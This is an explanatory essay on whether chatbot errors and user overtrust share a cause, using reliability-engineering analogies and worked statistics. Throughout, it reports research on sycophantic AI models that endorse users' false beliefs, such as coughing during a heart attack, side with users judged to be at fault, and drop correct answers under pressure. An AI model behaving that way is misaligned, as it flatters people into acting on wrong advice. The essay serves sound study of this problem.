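# Are AI Model Errors and User Overtrust Independent, or Do They Share a Cause?

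## What is being asked, and why multiplying two failure rates can mislead

People ask questions about health, money and law to AI chatbots, which are programs built on large language models. Some of the answers are wrong, and the harm comes mostly from wrong answers that people believe and act on. A quick way to estimate that harm is to multiply the chatbot's error rate by the rate at which users trust its answers, but this is accurate only if the two failures are unrelated. If something about chatbots both causes errors and makes users less wary, multiplying the rates will underestimate the harm.

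Suppose a man with a tightening chest tells a chatbot he has read that hard coughing can stop a heart attack. The chatbot kindly replies that coughing can bring relief, and he coughs instead of calling an ambulance. The man is invented, but the reply closely resembles an example from research. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models to sound friendlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's project page of the same title (2026) illustrates what a warmer model might write about coughing during a heart attack: "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Most models correctly identify the idea as a hoax. Resuscitation Council UK, in its *Statement on cough CPR*, warns that people having a heart attack could make their condition worse this way, and the experts in the American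 Heart Association's *Why 'cough CPR' doesn't work (and what to do instead)* (2025) see no need for coughing either. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) studies such conversations using a simulated patient who describes symptoms and then repeats a belief, graded on five levels of wrongness, over three further turns.

The coughing man's chatbot gave a false answer, and he acted on it. The false answer is a *model error*, meaning an answer that is wrong by a standard fixed before the user sees it. If a grader calls an answer wrong only after it has misled somebody, the two failures are linked by definition. The man's response was *acceptance*, which means adopting or acting on an answer without finding it wrong. Acceptance is a behaviour, so a high trust rating on a questionnaire does not establish it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) likewise separates how well users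 rate an assistant from what they think or write after using it.

A *joint failure* occurs when the model gives a wrong answer and the user accepts it. The user may still have acted reasonably, because anyone who relies on a source that is right 99 times in 100 will occasionally accept a wrong answer. *Overtrust* is a greater readiness to accept answers than their accuracy warrants. It can be seen in how often people accept wrong answers over many cases.

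### What the multiplication takes for granted

Suppose a chatbot gets 10 percent of its answers wrong and users accept 60 percent of its answers. A risk analyst multiplies 0.10 by 0.60 and reports a joint failure rate of 6 percent, or 60 wrong answers accepted out of every 1,000 answers given.

That last step assumes the two failures are *independent*, meaning that knowing one occurred does not change the probability of the other. In this example, users would have to accept wrong answers at the same rate as right ones. But they might be good at catching mistakes and accept only 20 of the 100 wrong answers, for a joint rate of 2 percent, or they might accept all 100, for a joint rate of 10 percent. Both outcomes are consistent with a chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time and users who accept 60 percent of all answers, so measuring those two rates more precisely would not show which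 is true. Somebody has to count how many of the wrong answers users accepted.

Assuming independence is also pessimistic in one respect, because it implies that users can't tell good answers from bad at all. If they have some ability to do so, and nothing else links the failures, the product of the two rates overstates the harm. A common cause raises the joint rate, so a joint rate close to the product might reflect two influences that cancel out.

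### Four reasons why two failures can go together

If someone does count and finds that users accept wrong answers more often than the overall acceptance rate would suggest, there are four possible causes, and they need different remedies.

A *common cause* is a factor that changes the probability of both failures, so that they occur together more often than their separate rates imply. If two alarm clocks are plugged into the wall, for example, a power cut at night stops both. The style of a chatbot's answers might be a common cause of error and overtrust. In an invented example, half of a chatbot's answers are plain; 5 percent of these are wrong, and users accept 40 percent. The other half are warm; 15 percent of these are wrong, and users accept 80 percent. Across all answers, 10 percent are wrong and users accept 60 percent, so multiplying the two rates predicts that users will accept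 a wrong answer 6 percent of the time. But if error and acceptance are independent within each style, this happens with 2 percent of plain answers and 12 percent of warm ones, which averages to 7 percent.

The gap is smaller than one might expect from a style that triples errors and doubles acceptance. Measuring the rates on the wrong kind of answer can mislead more. An analyst who tested only plain answers would predict a joint rate of 2 percent for a chatbot that always answers warmly, but the true rate would be 12 percent. Error and acceptance would also show no association within that chatbot, because all its answers share the same style. Question difficulty can be a common cause too. A hard question can make the model more likely to err and the person less likely to notice, and researchers who overlook this may attribute the effect to the chatbot's style.

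One failure can also cause the other, so the two can occur together without a shared cause. If a chatbot gets the name of a medicine wrong, the user may check its answer against the wrong leaflet and find no problem. The error itself then keeps the user from noticing it. Overtrust can also lead to model errors during a conversation, when a user accepts an early mistake, builds the next question on it, and gets another wrong answer as a result.

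Selection can make two unrelated things look associated because of which cases reach the observer. Restaurants with both poor food and a poor location tend to close, so among those still open, poor food goes with a good location, even though neither causes the other. Reports of AI harm are filtered in a similar way. In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man with bromide poisoning, which Live Science covered in *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. According to the case report, as quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting the chatbot. The case is a sobering example of how far people will act on what they take from a chatbot, though it is not clear that the chatbot was agreeing with a belief he had stated. But doctors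 saw him because he acted. A user who dismisses a bad answer does not end up in an emergency room, so a collection of such cases will make it look as if people accept nearly every error.

Chance can also make model errors and user overtrust look related when they aren't. Small studies of chatbots run this risk because errors are a minority of answers, and only errors carry information about joint failure. If users truly accept 60 percent of wrong answers, they will still accept eight or more in about one in six studies that contain ten wrong answers. More data reduces this problem but doesn't correct selection bias, because adding cases of the same kind only makes the biased result look more certain.

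### From reactors and aircraft to people using AI

Engineers met this problem long before chatbots, in machines with backup parts. If a pump fails once in a hundred demands, multiplying the failure rates predicts that two pumps will fail together once in ten thousand, and three once in a million. In *Tiger in the Fault Tree Jungle*, a conference paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Rubel (1976) reminded reliability analysts that their methods started from the random, independent failure of single components. He called this "clearly a simplistic view of real-world failures", although an enormously useful one. The tigers of his title were the hidden links that let several safeguards fail at once.

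On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to a cable seal while using a lit candle to look for air leaks, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) brochure *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975*. Thousands of cables burned for about seven and a half hours. The NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013) reports that the fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency core cooling systems and many of those of the neighbouring reactor. The plant had backups, but both the main systems and the backups depended on cables that one fire could reach. Only improvisation by the operators prevented damage to the reactor. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, concludes that "a common cause can defeat multiple barriers."

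A design error can do the same without a fire. One case Rubel collected involved a test reactor whose designers had put noise filters on the instruments meant to trigger a shutdown. The filters capped the signal, so the protection did not act and the core melted.

The formal treatment dates from the same period. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), published in October 1975, used the term "common-mode failure" for multiple failures that depend on a single initiating cause and are therefore more likely to occur together. The cause could be a shared property, process, environment or outside event. Later analysts settled on the term *common-cause failure* for the failure of several components from one shared cause. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) traces this history and cautions that analysts who neglect such dependencies may underestimate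 the risk.

Aviation's standard example is United Airlines Flight 232. In July 1989, the DC-10's tail engine broke apart in cruise flight, and the pilots lost all three of the hydraulic systems that powered the flight controls. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232 McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10* reports that 111 of the 296 people on board died. The aircraft had three hydraulic systems so that it could survive the loss of one, but all three had parts in the tail. *McDonnell Douglas D-10*, from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that debris from one burst fan disk damaged them together. The FAA's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, tells manufacturers to consider multiple failures from a common cause and to prevent single events from harming more than one redundant channel.

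AI safety researchers have adopted both the reasoning and the vocabulary. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10 percent of the time, so using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

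Dung and Mai write about techniques for making AI systems safe, but their argument also applies to users. A user who reads critically is a safeguard, often the last one. Developers rely on this backup. OpenAI's terms of use, quoted in Live Science's report on the bromide case, tell people not to treat the output as a sole source of truth. If whatever made the answer wrong also made the user less inclined to check it, the backup is more likely to fail when it is needed.

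The parallel is loose. Two pumps are much alike and can fail in the same way, but a language model and a human reader are different and fail differently. A shared cause would have to act through training or computation in the model and through judgement in the person, and evidence about one route is not evidence about the other. Chatbots are easier to study than reactors, however. Rubel expected virtually no statistics on the most serious reactor dependencies, because the extraordinary events that reveal them almost never happen. Wrong chatbot answers are plentiful, and an experimenter can randomly assign users to a friendly or a curt chatbot.

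### Three suspects and a test

Three traits of chatbot answers are the main candidates for a common cause. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what the user believes or wants, even when the user is wrong. *Warmth* is wording that leads users to infer friendliness and good intent, for example because it is empathetic, informal or validating. *Fluency* is how smooth, confident and well explained an answer sounds, whether or not it is true.

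Warmth and sycophancy often occur together, but they are distinct. Suppose a user in a medical emergency wrongly believes that coughing will help. The reply "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry you're alone with it. Coughing won't help; please call an ambulance now" is warm without being sycophantic. "Correct. Cough." is sycophantic and cold. Ibrahim and colleagues separate the two in their experiments by asking the same questions with and without a mistaken belief attached. For instance, a user asks for the capital of France and adds that he thinks it is London. Fluency differs from both because it has nothing to do with the user's opinions or feelings.

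A trait such as friendliness is a common cause of model errors and user overtrust only if it makes the chatbot err more often and also makes users more likely to accept its wrong answers. Both effects have to be tested, even though making a chatbot friendlier "might seem like a cosmetic change", as Lujain Ibrahim puts it in the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

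A trait must affect both how often the model is wrong and how often users accept its answers to make multiplication misleading. In the invented example above, if plain and warm answers are still wrong 5 and 15 percent of the time but users accept 60 percent of either kind, the joint rate falls back to exactly 6 percent. It is also 6 percent if acceptance stays at 40 and 80 percent but both styles are wrong 10 percent of the time. A trait that raises only errors or only acceptance may still be harmful, but it gives no reason to distrust the multiplication.

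The second part specifies wrong answers because a trait that makes people readier to accept correct ones helps them. Warm wording, by definition, leads people to think well of the speaker's intentions, but it doesn't necessarily make them believe the speaker's claims. Researchers are more tempted to take this part for granted than the first because the two reactions seem so close. People can like an adviser and still check the advice, and they can notice flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants' trust rose with moderate validation and fell once the answers became sycophantic. If a trait produced errors and also put users on their guard, multiplying the two failure rates would overestimate how often users accept wrong answers.

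When Ibrahim and colleagues write that warmth and accuracy "may not be independent by default", they mean the link between a trait and errors, which is the first part of the test. Whether errors and acceptance are independent is a separate question. A benchmark can establish the first part without users, and an experiment with scripted answers can establish the second part without a model making mistakes of its own. The two results can be combined only if both concern the same trait at a similar strength and the people in the experiment resemble those who will encounter the errors.

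## Defining the two failures and counting them together

The natural unit for counting joint failures is one user reading one answer to one question. Two people reading the same wrong answer therefore count as two chances for a joint failure, and one person asking ten questions counts as ten.

Deciding in advance what counts as wrong also keeps the error count accurate when facts change. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot. One question was which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment but changed to Guyana soon afterwards. Anyone who later graded the responses against the new facts would have marked correct ones as errors.

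Researchers disagree more about what counts as acceptance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a user starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and switches to it. This definition isolates the harm the advice does, but it leaves out users who start with a wrong answer and accept the model's confirmation of it. Sycophantic models produce this kind of case, so a study of sycophancy that used the narrow definition would miss much of what it was meant to measure.

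The choice can change the numbers a lot. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments about subjects such as skin cancer and deepfakes. When wrong AI advice contradicted a person's first judgment, the person rejected it 80 percent of the time. The AI was wrong in 23 percent of all cases. In 13 percent it contradicted the person, and in the other 10 percent the person had already made the same mistake. If those people kept their answers, a little over half of all the wrong advice ended in a joint failure, compared with a fifth of the wrong advice that contradicted the person.

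The measured rate of overtrust also depends on which cases are in the denominator. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), AI advice misled quiz teams in only 1.7 percent of the cases in which they had started with the right answer. Those cases include ones where the AI was also right, so the figure doesn't measure how often teams accepted wrong answers. When two AIs agreed on a wrong answer, more than 10 percent of teams that had started with the right answer abandoned it.

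### The acceptance nobody can observe

A grader can check every answer for errors, but a user can accept a wrong answer only when the model gives one. When the answer is right, a user who takes it on faith may behave just like one who would have caught a mistake. Most conversations therefore provide no observation of overtrust, which makes it hard to correlate with error.

It is tempting to use the acceptance of all answers instead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was wrong in 25 percent of trials. The outcomes, as percentages of all trials, were:

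| | Participant accepted | Participant overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 15.3 | 9.7 | 25 |
| AI correct | 54.2 | 20.8 | 75 |

Participants accepted 69.5 percent of all advice. Multiplying this by the error rate predicts joint failures in 17.4 percent of trials, but the actual figure was 15.3 percent. The prediction is too high because participants had some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, accepting 72 percent of the former and 61 percent of the latter. This comparison doesn't show whether the AI's errors fell where participants were least critical.

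Psychologists distinguish the two influences with signal detection theory, which measures a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong separately from their general readiness to accept advice. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the theory to people who check AI-assisted work. It scores them on both the errors they correct and the true statements they needlessly change, because someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score if only corrections counted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8 to 77.4 percent between two versions of the interface, and acceptance of wrong advice rose from 56.2 to 64.6 percent. A trait that made people readier to accept both kinds of advice in this way would meet the acceptance half of the test for a common cause, even though it would also help people whenever the model is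 right.

We need to know whether each user would have accepted the answer had it been wrong. This is defined for every conversation, but when the answer was correct, nobody can observe it directly, just as nobody can observe how a patient who took a drug would have fared without it. Experimenters can estimate how often users would accept a wrong answer by randomising which answers are correct. Yazan and colleagues showed each participant correct answers to three questions and wrong answers to the other three, chosen at random, and edited the answers so that the correct and wrong versions of each had a similar structure. The people who saw the wrong version of an answer can then stand in for those who saw the correct one.

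When experimenters randomise correctness, they decide how many answers are wrong, so the experiment can't show when the model errs by itself. Researchers have to measure that separately by running the model on the same questions in the same style. They can then check, question by question or style by style, whether the answers most likely to be wrong are also the ones whose errors users are most likely to accept.

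### From two rates to a joint rate

Suppose a chatbot answers plainly in half of its conversations and in an ingratiating style, full of praise and agreement, in the other half. Plain answers are wrong 5 percent of the time, and users accept 50 percent of the wrong ones. Ingratiating answers are wrong 15 percent of the time, and users accept 70 percent of the wrong ones. These figures are invented. With one question per conversation, 2,000 conversations would give:

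| Style | Answers | Wrong | Wrong and accepted | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1,000 | 50 | 25 | 2.5% |
| Ingratiating | 1,000 | 150 | 105 | 10.5% |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 130 | 6.5% |

The average error rate is 10 percent, and the average of the two acceptance rates is 60 percent. Their product is 6.0 percent, but the true joint rate is 6.5 percent.

Multiplying the probability that an answer is wrong by the probability that the user accepts it *given that it is wrong* always gives the joint rate, however the two failures are linked. Here that is 10 percent times 65 percent, since users accepted 130 of the 200 wrong answers. The product can be wrong when the acceptance rate comes from a different set of errors. An experimenter who shows users equal numbers of wrong plain answers and wrong ingratiating answers will measure an acceptance rate of 60 percent. That is too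 low for this chatbot, because three quarters of its errors are ingratiating and users are more likely to accept those.

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether an AI system is fit to deploy, estimates expected loss using the same rule. Each probability is conditional on the one before it and on the whole configured system, including its prompts, tools and safeguards. By that logic, if a developer rewrites the instructions that set a chatbot's tone, any acceptance rate measured earlier needs to be checked again.

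Experiments on overtrust often have good reasons to use unusual sets of errors. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the AI's advice was usually wrong, yet participants with access to it almost stopped saying that they didn't know. This is strong evidence that people defer to bad advice, but the acceptance rate for such a set of errors could be higher than in everyday use if the errors were unusually plausible, or lower if frequent errors made people more cautious.

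When the two rates come from separate sources, the gap between their product and the joint rate depends on one further number:

joint rate = pq + φ × √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here p is the error rate, q is the rate at which users would accept the chatbot's answers if they were wrong, and φ is the *phi coefficient*, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables, which is zero when they are independent. The term after the plus sign is the *covariance*, the amount by which the joint rate exceeds the product of p and q. In the example, the square root is about 0.147 and the covariance is 0.005, so phi is about 0.034.

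That looks negligible on a scale that runs to 1, but with these rates phi cannot get anywhere near 1. The joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, so at most 10 percent of answers can be both wrong and accepted. The largest possible phi is therefore

φ max = (min(p, q) − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

which is 0.04 divided by 0.147, or about 0.27. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, give this limit and show why an analyst should check it. If two events have probabilities of 30 and 20 percent and someone assumes a correlation of −1, the formula for the joint rate returns a probability of −0.123. The correlation between those two events can only lie between −0.327 and 0.763.

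Phi can be small even when the dependence is strong. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, give the example of the smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93. In their data, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients, yet phi is only 0.23. They recommend alternatives such as Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value it could have taken and is 0.83 for Leicester. For the chatbot, it is 0.005 divided by 0.04, or 0.125, so the link between the two failures is weak, but stronger than a phi of 0.034 suggests.

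For risk estimates, the most useful measure is probably the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures, which is 6.5 to 6.0, or 1.08. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that hospitals compute this ratio before adopting a language model. In their worked example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5 percent and the model errs in 7.5 percent. If these errors were independent, both would err in 0.71 percent of cases, but both err in 1.5 percent, 2.1 times as many. Phi is only about 0.10.

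The ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the larger of the two rates. Two pumps that each fail once in a hundred demands can fail together up to 100 times as often as multiplication predicts. If users would accept 60 percent of wrong answers, the ratio can't exceed 1.67, and if they would accept 90 percent, it can't exceed 1.11, because nearly every error gets through anyway. Analogies with reactors can therefore make this mistake seem larger than it is. Mechanical failures are rare enough for a shared cause to make joint failures many times more likely, but accepting a wrong answer is not rare.

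The clinicians' failure in the hospital example also differs from users' overtrust, because Amoei and colleagues count the errors clinicians make before they see the model's answer, not the model errors they accept. They warn that two readers who err independently when working apart may not do so once they interact. In one trial they cite, the model reproduced all of a clinician's listed diagnoses in 48 percent of sampled cases when it answered second, but in 3 percent when it answered first. They therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model.

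### When every conversation has the trait

The half-percentage-point excess in the chatbot example follows from a general formula. Let s be the share of conversations in the ingratiating style. Plain answers have error rate p₀ and acceptance rate q₀, and the ingratiating style adds d to the error rate and e to the acceptance rate. Error and acceptance are independent within each style.

The average error rate is p₀ + sd and the average acceptance rate is q₀ + se. Their product is

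p₀q₀ + s(p₀e + q₀d) + s²de

The true joint rate is the weighted average of the rates in the two styles, (1 − s)p₀q₀ + s(p₀ + d)(q₀ + e), which expands to

p₀q₀ + s(p₀e + q₀d) + sde

Subtracting the product from the joint rate leaves sde − s²de, or s(1 − s)de. In words:

covariance = share × (1 − share) × effect on error × effect on acceptance

For the chatbot, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.005. It would be zero if either effect were zero. Common-shock models in reliability engineering also split a joint failure rate into a shared part and an independent part.

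The share of conversations with the trait affects the covariance and the joint rate in different ways. The covariance is largest when half of the conversations have the trait, and it disappears when all of them do. The joint rate keeps rising:

| Share of ingratiating conversations | Product of the two average rates | True joint rate | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 25% | 4.1% | 4.5% | 0.029 |
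| 50% | 6.0% | 6.5% | 0.034 |
| 75% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 0.024 |
| 100% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0 |

If a developer moves every conversation from the plain style to the ingratiating one, the joint failure rate will more than quadruple. Yet an analyst will find no correlation between error and overtrust in the chatbot's logs after the change, because the style no longer varies. Similarly, if the power failed every night, two plug-in alarm clocks would never ring, and a log of their failures would show no correlation.

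A near-zero correlation between errors and overtrust inside one product is poor evidence against a common cause, mainly because companies tend to ship a chatbot with one personality to everybody, so a trait that matters may hardly vary within the product. To find the trait's effect, researchers have to compare versions with and without it, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they retrained models to be warmer and measured the effect on errors.

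Multiplying the error rate by the acceptance rate is accurate for the fully ingratiating chatbot if both rates come from ingratiating answers. But if the analyst takes the error rate from a benchmark in which the chatbot gave plain answers, and the acceptance rate from the current product, the estimate will be 5 percent times 70 percent, or 3.5 percent, which is a third of the true rate.

### The sign can change with the level

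Error and overtrust can be positively related within each model and negatively related across models. A more capable model makes fewer errors, and people may trust it more because it is usually right. A change of style within the same model may raise both errors and trust. In another invented example, each of two models uses each style half of the time:

| Model and style | Wrong | Wrong answers accepted | Joint failure rate |
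|---|---|---|---|
| Older, plain | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Older, ingratiating | 25% | 60% | 15.0% |
| Newer, plain | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Newer, ingratiating | 8% | 80% | 6.4% |

Multiplying the averages predicts a joint rate of 10.0 percent for the older model and 3.5 percent for the newer one. The true rates are 10.5 and 3.8 percent, so multiplication underestimates the harm from both models. But if someone combines equal numbers of conversations with each model, multiplication overestimates the harm, predicting a joint rate of 7.5 percent when the true rate is about 7.2 percent. Anyone who saw only the combined data might conclude that errors make users more careful, although the ingratiating style raises both errors and acceptance in each model.

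The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer considering a friendlier tone needs the comparison within a model. Someone estimating harm across the market should add up each model's joint failures rather than multiply market-wide averages.

The same confusion can arise with people. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted more AI sources besides the chatbot gave more accurate answers overall. But participants were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these sources than they usually did. Careful people may consult more sources and also answer more accurately, without the first causing the second. Similarly, a survey showing that trusting users encounter more errors would not establish whether making a given user more trusting would change anything.

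### Trust ratings are a poor substitute for behaviour

Trust ratings would avoid much of this trouble, because a researcher can ask for one after every answer, right or wrong, but they measure an attitude rather than behavior. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI through people's decisions. Most of the studies also collected trust ratings, but they argue that trust scores don't reveal whether reliance is appropriate. A person can distrust a system and still have to use it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) had a low opinion of AI's mathematics but relied on it heavily. One explained, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option".

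Trust ratings partly predict behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system also followed its advice more often, with a correlation of 0.425, which accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they followed it. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust, and only trust in the AI's competence predicted whether people changed their decision. A person's general propensity to trust may be even less useful, since earlier studies cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that it did not predict reliance on AI.

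*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) also cautions that even a rating that predicts behaviour can't distinguish good judgement from bad. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how far they trusted chatbots in general. An increase of one standard deviation in trust roughly doubled the odds that a participant would end up with the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, and raised those odds by about 70 percent when it was right. When the researchers analysed all answers together, trust had no detectable effect on accuracy, because the benefit and the damage cancelled out. They asked about trust after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how the task had gone.

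Behavioural measures also have weaknesses, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several. Simple agreement with the AI includes people who would have given the same answer without it. The "switch fraction" counts how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, so it omits anyone whose mistake the AI confirmed. "Weight of advice" suits numerical estimates and measures how far a person moves towards the AI's answer. Someone who first guesses 100, hears 200 from the AI and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. For joint failures, simple agreement with wrong answers comes closest to measuring acceptance, and comparison with a group without AI can show how many of those people would have been wrong anyway.

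### When joint failures are few or none

Suppose a tester examines 300 conversations and finds 30 wrong answers, all of which users rejected. The observed joint failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), a well-known warning against treating zero events as zero risk dates from 1983.

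With no failures in n independent trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate at 95 percent confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). Srivastava calculates that 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent, and 2,995 below 0.1 percent. The tester can say that fewer than about 1 percent of conversations end in a joint failure. But only the 30 wrong answers tested whether users catch errors, and users might still accept up to 9.5 percent of such answers. If a later version of the chatbot makes more errors, the 1 percent limit will no longer hold, even if users stay equally careful.

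Suppose users accept 2 of the 30 wrong answers, or 6.7 percent. The textbook formula, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve, gives a range from about −2 to 16 percent. If users accepted none, the range would have zero width, as if the tester were certain of the rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that such ranges miss the true value too often in small samples. Even with 100 questions, ranges meant to contain the true value 95 percent of the time did so only 92.5 percent of the time.

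For 2 acceptances in 30, the exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a range from 0.8 to 22.1 percent. This method is cautious by design, and Bowyer and colleagues prefer the slightly narrower Wilson interval, which runs from 1.8 to 21.3 percent, or a Bayesian one. With so few errors, the choice of method matters less than how wide all the intervals are. The result is consistent with users accepting anywhere from 2 to 20 percent of wrong answers.

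Estimating a range for the joint rate is also easier than finding evidence of a common cause, which requires comparing the joint rate with the rate predicted under independence. In the hospital example, the Wilson interval for shared errors runs from 0.9 to 2.5 percent, and the predicted rate is 0.71 percent. The data point to some dependence, but even if the prediction is exact, the joint rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.5 times the predicted rate.

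All of these intervals assume independent trials. Sixty observations from ten people who each see six wrong answers may contain much less information than 60 observations from people who see one each. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants were much readier than others to go along with wrong answers, and that some questions fooled people more than others. Their statistical model allows for both. Treating repeated answers from the same people as separate trials would make the intervals too narrow, and the effect of a few unusually trusting users could then be mistaken for a property of the chatbot.

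## Does sycophancy raise both errors and trust?

Sycophancy is the most obvious candidate for a common cause of model errors and user overtrust. A chatbot that endorses whatever its users believe will be wrong whenever they are, and most people like to hear that they are right. Experiments leave little doubt that sycophancy produces errors, but their results conflict on whether it increases people's trust.

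### One model, four personas

Naveed and Fain measured errors and trust with the same set of chatbots. They took one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and gave it different hidden instructions. An "objective" persona judged claims on their merits and changed its position only if the user offered new evidence or a good reason. A "soft-sycophantic" persona supported the user and disagreed only gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. A baseline version had no special instructions.

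| Persona | Correct on neutral questions | Correct after pressure | Cleared both sides of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 81.9% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 54% | 59.6% | 24.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 44.7% | 40.7% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The neutral questions come from a difficult multiple-choice exam and contain no opinion from the user. All four personas did about equally well on them, so the instructions did not make the model less knowledgeable. The next column uses questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer over several turns. The hard-sycophantic persona changed its answer within the first two turns on 86 percent of these questions, and the objective persona did so on 29 percent. For the last column, the researchers described each dispute twice, once from each side, and counted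 how often the persona told both people they were not in the wrong.

Few real users argue for a falsehood every time. In a gentler test, where the user suggested a wrong answer once, the model wrongly changed its answer in 10 percent of cases with the hard-sycophantic persona and 3 percent with the objective persona. When the user merely questioned the model's answer, the rates were 15 and 4 percent. The sycophantic instructions more than tripled the rate of these errors even under this milder pressure.

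To measure trust, Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week, with one of the personas. On a five-point scale, participants' trust averaged 3.73 for the objective persona and 4.26 for the baseline. Participants also found the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Moving from the objective persona to the baseline raised errors under pressure from 18 to 40 percent and trust by about half a point, as we would expect if the two shared a cause.

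Moving from the baseline to the hard-sycophantic persona, however, raised errors from 40 to 91 percent but did not significantly change ratings of trust, respect or satisfaction. The baseline may already have been agreeable enough. On one set of survey questions, it sided with the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for an unbiased model. A common cause would have to raise both errors and users' acceptance of them. Over this range, sycophancy raised errors, but the ratings give no sign that it raised acceptance.

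Even the comparison between the objective persona and the baseline does not show that people accept more errors. The people who rated trust never saw the wrong answers about misconceptions. They discussed policy proposals, which have no correct answer, so they had no model errors of that kind to accept. Participants changed their opinions in 36 to 39 percent of discussions, whichever persona they had. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using a persona's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between personas. The instructions also changed both tone and agreement, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

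### Chatbots that take the user's side

The best-known evidence that sycophancy raises trust comes from research on personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51 percent of the time.

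An "error" in this work is an answer that departs from human moral consensus. The readers set that standard by voting before any participant saw an answer, but it is less objective than a date or a diagnosis and reflects the norms of one online community. Cheng and colleagues checked that their results held when they used judgements from paid online workers instead.

They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four such dilemmas and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or agreed with the crowd. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Sycophantic replies strengthened people's belief that they were in the right by 62 and 43 percent in the imagined dilemmas and by 25 percent in the live chats. Those replies also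 made people less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways, by 28, 21 and 10 percent respectively. In an exploratory analysis of messages that participants wrote to the other person, 50 percent apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75 percent after non-sycophantic advice.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats and one of the other experiments, they also reported 6 to 9 percent more trust in the model and were 13 percent more likely to say they would return to it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had reported most of these results in a preprint with the same title. The preprint covered two experiments with 1,604 people and put the gap between models and humans at 50 percent. The *Science* version adds an experiment in which some participants believed a person had written the reply.

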